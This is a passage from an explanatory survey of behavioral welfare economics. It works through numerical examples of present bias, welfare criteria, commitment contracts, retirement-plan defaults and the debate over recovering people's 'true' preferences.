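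In the first of three experiments, with 1,373 people on an online education platform, researchers randomly varied the rewards for completing modules and for using a planning tool. They also measured how much people would pay to make a task easier. In every experiment, demand for help rose with the rewards for success, but by less than it would have if people had judged the benefits correctly.

Bronchetti and colleagues suggest that people are unsure or systematically wrong about what attention costs them, and find that experience and feedback don't necessarily correct this. Many people may therefore be more like the second or third customer than the first. The evidence is less direct for everyday inattention, because the experiments measure how people value help, not whether they read their bills. People who struggle to price an unfamiliar tool might also name similar amounts whatever the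 reward.

### Welfare when price decides what people consider

An analyst who knows exactly how attention works may be able to measure welfare without separate evidence of mistakes. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) does this for a rule in which each person considers only goods priced below her own threshold, then chooses the one she likes best. People have the same income and preferences but different thresholds. They choose between buying a single good and buying nothing, which everyone considers because it is free.

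Suppose 60 people in 100 buy a lamp at $20, 40 buy it at $30, a few still buy it just below $50, and nobody buys it at $50. Under Patel's rule, the lamp is worth $50 to everyone, because even people who consider it refuse to pay that much. The rule implies that the 60 who didn't buy it at $30 wanted it too, but didn't consider it because of its price.

Now the price rises from $20 to $30. The 40 people who keep buying lose $10 each, or $400. The 20 who stop valued the lamp at $50 and paid $20, so they lose $30 each, or $600. The total loss is $1,000. A standard analysis assumes that everyone considers the lamp and that people differ in how much they like it. On these assumptions, the 20 who stop buying valued it at between $20 and $30, so they lose about $5 each, or $100, and the total loss is only $500.

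Sales data can't show which analysis is right. Patel proves that his rule can explain any pattern of choices that the standard model can explain when an extra dollar is worth the same to people whatever their income. Supporting the rule therefore requires other evidence, such as the survey experiments he cites, in which a high price affected which smartphones half of the students considered. He acknowledges that real consumers probably differ in both tastes and attention.

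The $50 figure also requires that some people would consider the lamp whatever its price. If nobody looks at lamps above $50, the lamp may be worth more than $50, and sales give only a lower bound on the loss.

Patel's rule specifies which goods people consider but not why they ignore the rest. If considering the lamp at $20 took $4 worth of effort for each of the 20 people who stopped buying it, they now save that effort and lose $26 each instead of $30.

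## Present bias and the choice of a point of view

If a shopper overlooks a hidden tax, we can show it to her and see what she buys next. Information helps less with present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, because the person may already have the facts. In an early example, a woman planned to do a task but put it off when the day came, although she knew exactly what it involved both times. An analyst who wants to say whether she was right to put it off has to choose between two well-informed opinions she held at different times.

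### A hundred dollars today

The usual model of present bias is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A person values a stretch of time as

u(now) + β × [δ × u(next period) + δ² × u(the period after) + …],

where u is the utility of what she consumes in a period. The factor δ is ordinary impatience, which shrinks rewards a little more with each period of delay. The factor β is below 1 and applies once to everything that isn't immediate. Without β, she would rank two dated rewards the same way whenever we asked her.

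Suppose Norma has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, values every dollar equally, and spends money on the day she gets it. She can have $100 today or L dollars tomorrow. If she chooses today, tomorrow's money counts as 0.7 × L, so she waits only if L is more than $142.86. If she had chosen yesterday, β would have reduced both rewards equally, and she would have waited for anything above $100. When L is between $100 and $142.86, her two choices conflict.

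Economists have four ways of judging such a conflict. The table shows which option each one ranks higher.

| Criterion | L = $90 | L = $120 | L = $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | $100 today | Waiting | Waiting |
| Pareto criterion across selves | No ranking | No ranking | Waiting |
| Unambiguous choice relation, P* | $100 today | No ranking | Waiting |
| Temptation preferences | $100 today | Waiting, unless she has to resist the $100 | Waiting |

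### Treating β as an error

The long-run criterion drops β and measures Norma's welfare using δ alone. By this measure, she makes a $20 mistake if she takes $100 today instead of $120 tomorrow.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used this criterion to work out taxes on "sin" goods, which are pleasant now and harmful later. A β of 0.7 would explain the earlier examples of people who count only 70% of the harm that chips or cigarettes do to them. Ignoring the other 30% is a bias, and a reason for a tax, only if the correct view is the long-run one rather than the smoker's view at the moment of lighting up.

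### Asking each self

Another approach, the multi-self Pareto criterion, treats Norma as a series of selves, one for each day, and ranks one outcome above another only if every self prefers it. At $120, yesterday's self wants to wait and today's self doesn't, so the criterion ranks neither outcome above the other.

The missing ranking at $90 is harder to defend, since Norma would take the $100 both yesterday and today. It is missing because tomorrow's self disagrees. Economists usually assume that a self cares only about the present and the future, so tomorrow's self prefers $90 to nothing and doesn't care that Norma had $100 the day before. That self would object even if L were $1. Bernheim and Rangel point out that on this criterion, saving everything for the last day of one's life always counts as optimal, even for someone with no present bias, because her last self would lose from any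 other plan.

### Why P* says less over longer periods

P* ranks waiting above the $100 if Norma never takes the $100 when waiting is possible. It therefore ranks the two options except in the range where her choice yesterday conflicts with her choice today.

The range widens when the reward is further away. Suppose Norma can have $100 on Monday or $250 on Thursday. If she can commit on Monday, she picks the $250, which counts as $175. Now suppose she has to decide day by day, and can also stop on Tuesday with $124 or on Wednesday with $176. On Wednesday she would take the $176, because Thursday's $250 counts as only $175. On Tuesday she would foresee this and take the $124, because Wednesday's $176 counts as only $123.20. On Monday she foresees that she would stop on Tuesday, and Tuesday's $124 counts as only $86.80, so she takes the $100.

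She has now chosen the $100 with the $250 available, so P* doesn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel prove how far this can go if the analyst accepts every choice, however many steps it takes, and people foresee their own behavior. Setting the utility of consuming nothing at zero, a plan c is unambiguously better than a plan d exactly when

u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + … > u(d₁) + β[δu(d₂) + δ²u(d₃) + …].

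The right side is the value of d to someone who can commit to it on the first day. The left side applies β once more for each further day of delay, which is the most that a sequence of tempting offers can lower the value of c. Thursday's reward must therefore exceed $100 / 0.7³, or $291.55, for P* to rank it above Monday's $100. The threshold is about $1,214 for a reward a week later and about $4.4 million for one 30 days later. Bernheim and Rangel accept that when periods are short, the criterion may be useful for brief procrastination but not for retirement saving.

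They recover something close to the long-run view by discarding choices made in steps and keeping only those that settle a whole plan at once. For a person who divides a fixed sum over her lifetime and can save or borrow at a fixed interest rate, the only optimal plan is then the one she would choose on the first day. Present bias (β) still tilts that choice toward immediate spending, but it has little effect if the first period is short. They also show that the optimal plans are those that pass a more careful version of the Pareto test, which allows for any attitude that later selves might have toward the past.

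This result is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on which choices are still possible on each date. Suppose the $120 tomorrow comes with an extra cent that Norma would have received yesterday. She can't choose between the two packages today, because yesterday is over. Only her choice yesterday compared them, and she chose to wait, so P* now ranks waiting higher. Without the cent, P* doesn't rank the two options. When people can adjust their spending on every date, nearly any two plans differ a little on the first day, and only the first day's choice compares them. Later choices are excluded because they can't change the past, and that isn't evidence that they were mistaken.

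### When resisting is a cost

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different account of self-control in 2001. In their model a person has one stable ranking but finds it unpleasant to turn down a tempting option. The value of a menu to her is

the highest u(x) + v(x) on the menu − the highest v(y) on the menu,

where u is how good an option is and v is how tempting it is. If she takes the most tempting option, the two v terms cancel and she gets its u. If she takes another, she pays the difference in temptation as a cost of resisting.

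Suppose a reward tomorrow doesn't tempt Norma, while an immediate one has a v of three-sevenths of its amount. She then waits only if L is more than $142.86, as she does with a β of 0.7, but the conclusion about her welfare is different. If L is $120, waiting would leave her with $120 minus $42.86 for the effort of resisting, or about $77, so she is right to take the $100. She would be better off still if nobody had offered her the $100, because she would then have the full $120.

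The choice of model affects the case for sin taxes. A $25 tax on the immediate reward cuts it to $75, and under either model Norma then waits for the $120. By the long-run criterion, she gains $20. In the temptation model, resisting the $75 lowers her welfare by about 32, to about 88, so she is worse off than when she gave in. A ban on the immediate reward, or a tax high enough to remove the temptation, would give her 120 under both models.

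The two models do differ in how much Norma would pay in advance to remove the $100 option. If L is $150, she waits under both. Someone with a β of 0.7 who foresees that she will wait gains nothing from removing the option, while someone with temptation preferences would give up almost $43 to avoid having to resist it. To use this test, an analyst needs reliable evidence of what people will pay to limit their own options.

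### Is the view from a distance better?

One argument for the long-run criterion is that Norma holds the long-run view on every day except the one when the $100 is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel reply that we could also count how often people face each kind of choice, and that this might favor the short-run view. For example, most people buy lunch when they are hungry and rarely plan it a week ahead.

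Another argument for favoring the long-run view is that people often ask for help sticking to their plans. But Norma has to ask for it before the reward arrives, when she already wants to wait. Asking her which of her choices to trust has the same problem, because her answer can affect what she does only if she gives it in advance.

Deciding in advance is not obviously better either. Bernheim and Rangel describe the opposite worry, that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overintellectualize it from afar. A traveler may plan to visit museums every afternoon of a trip, then spend those afternoons in a café. Perhaps she lacks discipline, or perhaps she forgot while planning how much she likes cafés. A government that enforced her itinerary would favor her judgment while planning over her judgment on the trip. Norma's case is at least as hard. She knows both amounts and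 both dates, so there is no obvious misunderstanding for Bernheim's test to find.

Bernheim and Rangel think some drug use involves such a misunderstanding. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict a reward. They cite evidence from neuroscience that repeated use of an addictive drug makes this system malfunction when the user encounters cues associated with the drug, such as the corner where he used to buy it. Because he processes information badly around these cues, they recommend relying on choices he makes away from them, including commitments made in advance.

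This is a much narrower claim than the long-run criterion. It doesn't apply to drug use away from the cues, or to Norma's $100. It is also hard to check, because moving the user away from the cues changes more than his forecasts. He may stop craving the drug and then underestimate what craving is like, as the earlier experiment with heroin addicts suggests. To show that a choice made near the cues was a mistake, we would want to correct the faulty forecast without changing the craving, and it isn't clear how.

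### What people will do to bind themselves

Someone who knows that she is present-biased should want to limit her future options. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies of commitment contracts, which typically make people forfeit money if they miss a goal. High demand for these contracts looks like evidence that people side with their long-run view.

To test this, the researchers offered contracts to 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose $80 with no conditions, or $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. A person without self-control problems has nothing to gain from the condition. But 64% chose the conditional $80 when the target was eight visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

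The researchers also offered contracts that paid $80 only if members went fewer than eight, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, and people who accepted one kind of contract were more likely to accept the other. Presumably few people need help both to exercise more and to exercise less. The researchers checked that members weren't confusing the two offers, and suggest that many accepted because they misjudged what a contract was worth. A treatment that made members more aware of their self-control problems made them less likely to accept a contract for more visits.

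Ordinary payments for each visit provide a less erratic measure. If a member expects to go to the gym eight times, a small raise of 10 cents a visit should be worth about 80 cents to her. If she would pay more than that for the raise, she must also value the extra visits it will lead her to make. On average, members valued each extra visit at between $1.78 and $3.00 on top of the payment. Many members therefore wanted to exercise more than they expected to. This confirms that what people plan conflicts with what they do, but the wish to exercise more is still one they express when planning.

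Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55, while gym members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. This gap gives an analyst a better reason to discard a choice than present bias does. A woman who skips the gym today because she is sure she will go tomorrow is making a prediction, and an analyst can use her attendance record to show that it is wrong. If she would go today once she accepted that her prediction was wrong, her choice to skip meets both of Bernheim's conditions for a mistake.

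The researchers estimate that the contracts left people who accepted them worse off by an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 for the three targets. Some missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going and then crammed in too many visits at the end. A subsidy for each visit, offered to everyone, did more good for the same increase in exercise, and the researchers estimate that the best subsidy is $7.54. It is so high partly because present-biased members also discount payments that come later.

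These welfare figures depend on the long-run criterion. Each visit brings an estimated $9.66 of later benefits. Members ignore roughly $4.39 of that, which the researchers count as harm members do to themselves. If members have temptation preferences, an analyst would also have to subtract the effort of resisting the temptation to stay home.

### Is impatience partly an arithmetic error?

Much of the evidence for β comes from choices between sums of money. People demand a very high annual return to wait a few weeks and a much lower one to wait several years, which a β below 1 can help explain. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that the pattern arises mostly because delayed payments are hard to value.

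One experiment adapted Oprea's method of taking the risk out of lotteries to take the delay out of delayed payments. Subjects valued sums such as $50 in 12 months, and also $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% and paid at once. The shrunken sum is worth $30.64, however patient the subject is. Subjects undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, so they seemed less impatient over longer "delays". With real delays, implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. With shrinking, it fell by 4.8 points, 86% as much. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the shrinking tasks gave a β of 0.85, even though nobody had to wait. Among the 500 people who did both kinds of task, those who gave low values in one tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.34).

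In a second experiment, 645 people also said how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some of their choices. When they were certain and consistent, their impatience fell with longer delays only 10% as steeply as in other choices. The researchers conclude that errors account for "at least 90%" of the fall. In a third experiment, they wrote amounts or dates as algebraic expressions and set a 25-second time limit, which made impatience fall more steeply with delay.

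The 90% figure relies partly on how confident people were in their choices, and the experiments on gambles showed that people can doubt a choice for reasons unrelated to error. People who feel certain may also have different attitudes to waiting. The objection that critics raised to the riskless lotteries also applies to the 86% figure. A subject who took "shrunk 12 times" to mean a year's delay would apply her real impatience to it. The researchers stressed that they would pay at once, and for this figure they used only the kind of task each person did first, which should limit the confusion. Oprea told his critics that he had never claimed lotteries and their riskless versions were identical. That defense is less useful here, because 86% is the share of the pattern due to error only if the two kinds of task are about equally hard.

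The delayed payments in that comparison were also hypothetical, since nobody could wait up to seven years to be paid. But in a separate experiment with 500 people and real food-delivery vouchers, impatience again fell more steeply among those who were unsure or inconsistent.

Some present bias remains even so. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future and kept the gap between them the same, implied annual impatience fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. The fall was unrelated to how unsure people were, and in the shrinking tasks the effect reversed. The researchers consider this a sounder way to measure present bias than fitting the model to the whole curve, and it gives a much smaller estimate. They haven't tested whether their results extend from money to consumption. The gym estimates rely on attendance as well as valuations of money, so they may be less affected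 by the problem.

Enke and colleagues say that policy should treat the pattern in choices about money as an error to reduce. Their view does not necessarily support the long-run criterion, because this error differs from present bias. With present bias, Norma changes her mind as the reward approaches, and the long-run criterion favors her earlier choice. If she instead undervalues tomorrow's $120 because she finds delays hard to value, she may make the same error about any one-day wait, and so may already have preferred the $100 when she considered the choice yesterday. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, report that discounting is often hyperbolic even when neither payment is immediate. If Norma made the same error on both days, her choices would be consistent, P* would rank the $100 above the $120, and her earlier choice would be no better than her later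 one. An analyst could discover the error only by testing whether she can value a delayed payment.

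## Default effects and the cost of opting out

Present bias can also keep workers in their employer's default retirement-plan arrangement. In Laibson's example, more than twice as many employees are in the savings plan when they have to opt out as when they have to sign up. Some who keep the default may be procrastinating. Others may find the paperwork a real burden, may never have thought about the choice, or may take the default as advice. To choose a good default, an employer needs to know what workers lose by staying with it and what they would lose by leaving.

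### The as-if cost and how much of it is real

Suppose a worker would change her contribution rate if that made her more than $500 better off, but not for less. She behaves as if opting out of the default costs $500, so $500 is her as-if cost. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, describe her as choosing the rate x with the highest value of

u(x) − k if x is not the default, or u(x) if it is,

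where u(x) is what a rate is worth to her and k is her as-if cost. Her welfare follows the same formula with πk in place of k. Here π is the share of the as-if cost that she really bears. If π is 1, she is right to stay unless she would gain more than $500 by leaving. If π is 0, she should leave for any gain at all.

Her choices can reveal k but not π, which depends on why she stays.

| Why she keeps the default | π |
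|---|---|
| Opting out takes as much effort as her behavior suggests | 1 |
| She overestimates the effort | Between 0 and 1 |
| She is present-biased and knows it | β |
| She is present-biased and always sure she will do it tomorrow | 0 |
| She never thinks about it | 0 |
| She takes the default as advice, but it carries no information | 0 |

Present bias has two rows because its effect depends on how she expects to behave later. Suppose opting out takes $350 worth of effort now, the benefits come later, and her β is 0.7. She will opt out only if the later benefits exceed $350 / 0.7 = $500. Her as-if cost is therefore $500, of which $350 is real.

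Now suppose each day at the wrong rate costs her $1, and she believes she will opt out tomorrow. Opting out today costs $350, while opting out tomorrow seems to cost about $246, so she waits. She reasons the same way every day. After two years she has lost $730 to avoid $350 of effort, and an analyst who assumes she is rational will infer an as-if cost that grows the longer he observes her. Both values of π in the table rely on the long-run criterion. An analyst who instead uses her preferences on the day she chooses would count the full $500 in the first case.

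The last row is the least certain. If the employer knows something about what suits its workers, following its default may be sensible. But when one firm began enrolling new employees automatically, employees it had not enrolled this way didn't move to the new default rate, which they might have done if they had taken it as advice.

Workers might also treat a default as a starting point and move only partway from it. The as-if cost can't describe this, but the two explanations make different predictions. Suppose an employer raises the default from 3% to 6% of pay. If opting out is costly, fewer workers will choose 8%, because some who would have left 3% for 8% will find 6% close enough to stay. If workers treat the default as a starting point, more of them may end up at 8%. Goldin and Reck cite studies of retirement saving, charitable giving, taxi tips and office thermostats that fit the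 first prediction.

### When it pays to make everyone choose

Suppose 100 workers each behave as if opting out of the default costs $500. The default suits 60 of them, and the other 40 lose $300 each by staying. Nobody opts out, because $300 is less than $500. If the employer requires every worker to choose a contribution rate, the 40 gain $12,000 in total, but all 100 bear the cost of choosing. That cost is $50,000 × π, where π is the share of the $500 that is a real cost to the worker. The gains exceed the costs only if π is below 12,000 / 50,000, or 0.24.

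Most of the cost falls on the 60 workers who had nothing to gain. If the employer could require only the other 40 to choose, doing so would be worthwhile whenever π was below 0.6.

Suppose the employer instead changes the default to a rate that all 40 want. Together they gain $12,000, but if each of the other 60 loses $200, the losses cancel the gain. Nobody opts out before or after the change, so π doesn't affect the result.

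Goldin and Reck prove that, unless everyone wants the same option, making everyone choose is the best policy if π is low enough and the worst if π is high enough. Workers who stay with a default would gain less by leaving than their as-if cost of opting out. If that cost is entirely real (π = 1), forcing them to leave it can only hurt them.

An employer can get a similar result by setting a default so unattractive that everyone leaves it, such as a very high contribution rate. This is riskier than requiring an answer, because a worker who never looks at her paperwork will be stuck with the bad rate.

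### A company that required an answer

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial company that had inadvertently made new employees choose whether to join its savings plan. Until November 1997, they had 30 days to return a form stating their choice. The form came in a packet with legally required forms, and only 5% of employees failed to return it. The company then switched to a telephone system, under which new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called.

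The researchers compared people hired between January and July 1997 with people hired in the same months of 1998. Requiring an answer raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points. Three months after they joined, employees who had to answer were saving at rates that employees under the telephone system took 30 months to reach. Much of the enrollment gap therefore seems to have come from delay rather than a settled wish to stay out.

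The company changed other features of the plan at the same time, for example by letting employees borrow from their accounts. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made the plan more attractive, so the effect of requiring an answer may be larger than estimated. But they can't separate this effect from that of replacing a paper form with a telephone call. Enrollment figures also don't measure how burdensome employees found the decision.

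To judge when requiring workers to choose a savings rate is worthwhile, the researchers use a model in which opting out is easier on some days than on others. Waiting for an easy day can be sensible, but present-biased workers wait too long. By the long-run criterion, making everyone choose is best when workers procrastinate badly and need very different savings rates. If they procrastinate little, a default near the middle is better when they want similar rates, but when they want very different rates, the best default may suit one group and prompt the others to opt out.

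In the 2005 version of the paper, Carroll and colleagues add that the case for making workers choose is stronger if workers wrongly expect to act soon, and weaker if they know little about finance, because they may choose badly. The researchers also point out that a single parent short of cash and an older employee with little saved need different savings rates, so no single default will suit both.

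### Does the best default depend on the explanation?

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, compare several explanations for default effects: opting out is costly, workers procrastinate, they don't pay attention, and the default serves as a starting point. They also vary the welfare-relevant domain.

The domain matters most when workers are present-biased. The worker with a β of 0.7 acts as if opting out costs $500 if she has to do it today, but $350 if she decides in advance. An analyst who accepts only the choice made in advance will set π at 0.7, and one who accepts only the choice made on the day will set it at 1. If he accepts both, he can't say whether she should opt out for a gain of $400. But he can still say that the 100 workers in the earlier example shouldn't all have to choose, because even a π of 0.7 is well above 0.24.

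For the companies they studied, Bernheim and colleagues found that the best default was much the same under the different explanations. Goldin and Reck reach a similar result with data from the same companies. In the company they discuss in most detail, the employer adds 50 cents for each dollar an employee saves, up to 6% of pay. Among defaults between 0 and 15%, 6% is the best whatever the value of π, and it is also the one that the fewest workers opt out of. Without the employer's contribution, the best default would lie nearer the middle of the rates workers want.

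Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2003 that employers choose the default that the fewest people opt out of. This often works, since it spares people effort and tends to leave them near the rate they want. But it ignores how a new default affects people who would accept either one. Suppose raising the default makes two more workers opt out, while 90 who would accept either default gain $50 each. If the as-if cost of opting out is $500, the two lose at most $1,000 together and the 90 gain $4,500, yet an employer following the rule would keep the old default.

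In a later paper, Bernheim and Jonas Mueller-Gastell (2020) look for a more general rule. They find that minimizing a weighted count of opt-outs is approximately optimal when the employer and the workers agree about what saving is worth. They derive this for limiting cases and use simulations to check that it holds approximately in others.

### What $162 of effort would mean

Goldin and Reck estimate as-if costs by fitting a model to employees' contribution rates. They infer which rates people want from the choices of those who opt out. They infer how strongly people respond to the return on saving from the number who choose exactly 6%, where the employer's contribution stops rising. They then calculate how large an as-if cost would explain why so many others stay with the default. Because people with low as-if costs are the most likely to opt out, Goldin and Reck have to assume that these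 costs are unrelated to how much people want to save.

They estimate that 40% of employees have no as-if cost of opting out. The average across all employees is $2,028 at the median salary of $40,000, and a tenth of employees have as-if costs above 15% of their pay.

Making everyone choose is better than a 6% default if π is below 0.08, which corresponds to a real opt-out cost of about $162 for an average employee on the median salary. At her hourly wage of $19, opting out would have to take more than eight hours to cost that much. If it took two hours, she would have to value her time at about $80 an hour for the cost to be that high. Goldin and Reck think the real cost is probably lower, which would favor making everyone choose. Bernheim and colleagues had used the equivalent of a π of about 0.01 in some of their calculations, but they paid little attention to extreme defaults because the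 law limits contribution rates.

Making everyone choose is still the riskier policy. Compared with giving each employee her preferred rate at no cost, the 6% default loses between 0.4% and 0.5% of pay across all values of π. Making everyone choose loses nothing if π is 0, but 4.4% of pay if π is 1. Under the 6% default, the people who opt out tend to have low as-if costs, so the loss depends less on whether those costs are real.

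For an employee on $40,000, making everyone choose therefore saves about $160 if π is 0 and loses about $1,560 if π is 1. An employer who thought these were the only possibilities would have to be over 90% sure that π was 0 to justify making everyone choose. In the version published in 2022, Goldin and Reck again conclude that an employer can't identify the best policy without a view about π.

These calculations assume that employees choose well once they opt out. If they save too little even when they think about it, a default may leave them better off than their own choices would. Goldin and Reck find that the case for making everyone choose disappears, even with a π of 0, if employees would save about 7% less than they should. If the error is much larger, the best default rises toward the 15% limit. The argument for making people choose holds only if they are bad at deciding whether to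 opt out but fairly good at picking a rate.

### Workers the default doesn't sway

An employer that cannot measure as-if costs may still want to know how many workers prefer to be in the plan. Goldin and Reck (2018; final version published 2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, estimate this from workers who would make the same choice under either default.

The data come from a health care and insurance company that switched to automatic enrollment in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of new employees joined the plan. Afterwards, 85.9% were enrolled and 14.1% opted out. Each employee faced only one default, so nobody can observe directly which employees the default swayed.

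The researchers assume that the employees hired before and after the change are similar, and that making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it. On these assumptions, the 49.1% who signed up would also have stayed in if the company had enrolled them, and the 14.1% who opted out would not have signed up if they had needed to enroll themselves. These consistent choosers make up 63.2% of employees. If their choices show what they prefer, 77.7% of them (49.1 / 63.2) prefer to be in the plan.

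Applying 77.7% to everyone also requires assuming that whether the default affects a person's choice is unrelated to whether she prefers to enroll. Goldin and Reck call this assumption consistency independence. The table compares it with other assumptions.

| Assumption about the 36.8% who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enroll | Share of all employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|---|
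| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same age, sex, race and pay | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they follow the default because they have less at stake | 56% | 69% |

The data cast doubt on the second row. In groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of those consistent choosers preferred to enroll, so employees who follow the default are probably less likely to want to enroll. The third row adjusts for characteristics the company recorded, but employees of the same age and pay may still differ in ways that affect both their preferences and their response to a default.

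The estimate in the last row allows for one such difference. If people choose for themselves only when enrolling matters a lot to them, those who follow the default are closer to indifferent and more evenly divided over whether to enroll. This estimate requires assumptions about how the benefits of enrolling vary within each group.

An employer could learn more by making the decision easier for some employees at random. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with an imaginary company that asks customers to share their data. At first, 75% of customers choose consistently, and 40% of all customers consistently choose to share. When the decision becomes easier, these figures rise to 95% and 45%. Only a quarter of the 20% who become consistent want to share, compared with just over half of those who were consistent at first. This is evidence about people whose choice depends on the default, for whom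 the unambiguous choice relation doesn't rank the options.

Goldin and Reck's method can't detect an error that people make under both defaults. If a worker stays out of the plan under either default only because she is present-biased, they will count her as someone who prefers not to enroll. This problem doesn't arise when someone puts off the decision but chooses well when she finally makes it.

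### When other people pay for a better choice

Employees also tend to keep the health plan they already have. Goldin and Reck cite two studies that first estimated the as-if costs of switching plans in the thousands of dollars. The estimates fell to the hundreds once the studies allowed for people who hadn't considered switching. Even the remaining cost may not be real. In *Rationalizations and mistakes* (2018), Goldin and Reck also ask whether real costs explain why some people don't claim social benefits.

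Insurance differs from retirement saving because one person's choice can change the price for others. Benjamin Handel's 2013 paper *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets: When Nudging Hurts* is about this problem. Adverse selection occurs when healthy people leave a plan and the cost per remaining member rises.

Suppose ten healthy and ten sick employees have extra coverage, which costs the insurer $200 for each healthy person and $800 for each sick one. The insurer charges everyone the average cost, $500. Five of the healthy employees value the coverage at only $150 but have never got around to dropping it. The other five value it at $550, and the sick employees value it at more than $800.

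A reminder now prompts the first five to leave. Each is $350 better off, but total surplus rises by only $50 for each of them, because covering each one cost $50 more than she thought the coverage was worth. The average cost of covering those who remain is $600, so the price rises to $600 and the other five healthy employees leave too. Their coverage was worth $350 more to each of them than it cost to provide. Everyone who left chose correctly at the price she faced, but the reminder reduces total surplus by $1,500 overall, even if π is 0.

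### When workers can catch up later

Taha Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2019) applies Goldin and Reck's approach to saving over time, where the effect of a default can fade as a career goes on. At the company that stopped requiring an answer, for example, employees took up to 30 months to reach the savings rates that others had chosen at once. Someone who starts late may also save more later to make up for it.

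Whether a worker can change her rate later affects both what she loses by staying and what an analyst should infer from her inaction. In the example of the 100 workers, suppose the $300 loss assumes that a worker keeps the wrong rate for good. If she can correct it next year and make up most of the difference, she may lose only $60. A smaller as-if cost, perhaps $100 instead of $500, would then explain why she stays.

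If the as-if cost and the gain from making everyone choose both fall to a fifth of what they were, making everyone choose is still worthwhile only if π is below 0.24. But the real effort of opting out hasn't changed, so π rises. Suppose that effort is worth $50 per person. With an as-if cost of $500, π is 0.1, and making everyone choose gains $12,000 for $5,000 of effort. With an as-if cost of $100, π is 0.5, and the same effort gains only $2,400.

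## Whether there is a true preference to recover

Goldin and Reck assume in their calculations that each worker has a contribution rate that would suit her best, even if she never gets around to choosing it. But a worker may follow the default because she has no settled view about saving. An analyst who corrects her choice for the effect of the default will then get a number that doesn't describe anything she wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that much of behavioral welfare economics goes wrong in this way.

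Infante and colleagues criticize a method they call preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. When a person's choices are inconsistent, the analyst treats some of them as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and judges her welfare by that. Infante and colleagues think this amounts to picturing a rational agent who knows what the person really wants but is trapped inside a psychological shell of inattention, impatience and habit.

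### Joe at the dessert counter

The standard test case comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. The director of a cafeteria knows that customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter, and she has to decide what goes first. Suppose one customer, Joe, takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first. The argument for purifying his choices has four steps:

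1. The position of a dish on the counter makes no difference to how good it is for Joe.
2. If the position changes what he takes, faulty reasoning must be responsible.
3. If he reasoned correctly, he would take the same dish under both displays.
4. That dish is the one he truly prefers, and his welfare depends on getting it.

Joe would probably agree with the first premise, since he doesn't care where his dessert stood. Infante and colleagues also accept that such choices seem irrational in this sense.

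The second premise is harder to defend. Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Joe could have all four and still choose whichever dish he sees first. He has looked at both dishes, he knows what is in them, and picking one takes no arithmetic. He would lack self-control if he had decided on fruit and then given in to the cake, but he made no earlier decision, and he wants the cake because he saw it first.

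Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. Some energy suppliers sell the same product at different rates, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. This can reasonably be called a mistake, because price ranks the suppliers regardless of a customer's tastes. There is no such ranking for cake and fruit, or for mugs and money. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it. Others, who had to choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

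For the third premise, Sugden imagines a "SuperReasoner", a perfectly rational, strong-willed and well-informed version of the same person. None of these abilities would stop Joe's SuperReasoner from wanting whatever he sees first. He might want to be consistent, but the rules of rational choice don't determine which consistent pattern he should follow. For example, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, but it permits being cautious both times or bold both times and gives no reason to prefer either. Similarly, Joe could be consistent by always taking cake or always taking fruit.

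Even if the SuperReasoner had a definite favorite, the fourth premise would still need an argument. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) points out that if she knew everything that is publicly known, she might have no desire to read. We can't infer from this whether reading is in her interests now.

Psychology doesn't fill these gaps. It can explain both of Joe's choices by the tendency of prominent things to attract attention, without mentioning a separate ranking of desserts that attention distorts. Infante and colleagues complain that economists never describe the psychology of the inner agent and take its rationality for granted. Joe may still have such a ranking, but this leaves the analyst without evidence that he does.

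Thaler and Sunstein had partly conceded this. In a 2003 article they wrote that if the display affects what customers take, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". They concluded that the director can't simply give people what they would choose on their own, so she should choose what is best for them. But in their 2008 book *Nudge* they promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves". If Joe has no ranking until he reaches the counter, the director can't use his judgment to decide what to put there.

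### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists think people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. Bernheim agrees, and his method doesn't need an inner agent. Bernheim asks only whether Joe understood the dishes each time he chose. If Joe did, both choices count, and the unambiguous choice relation ranks neither dish above the other.

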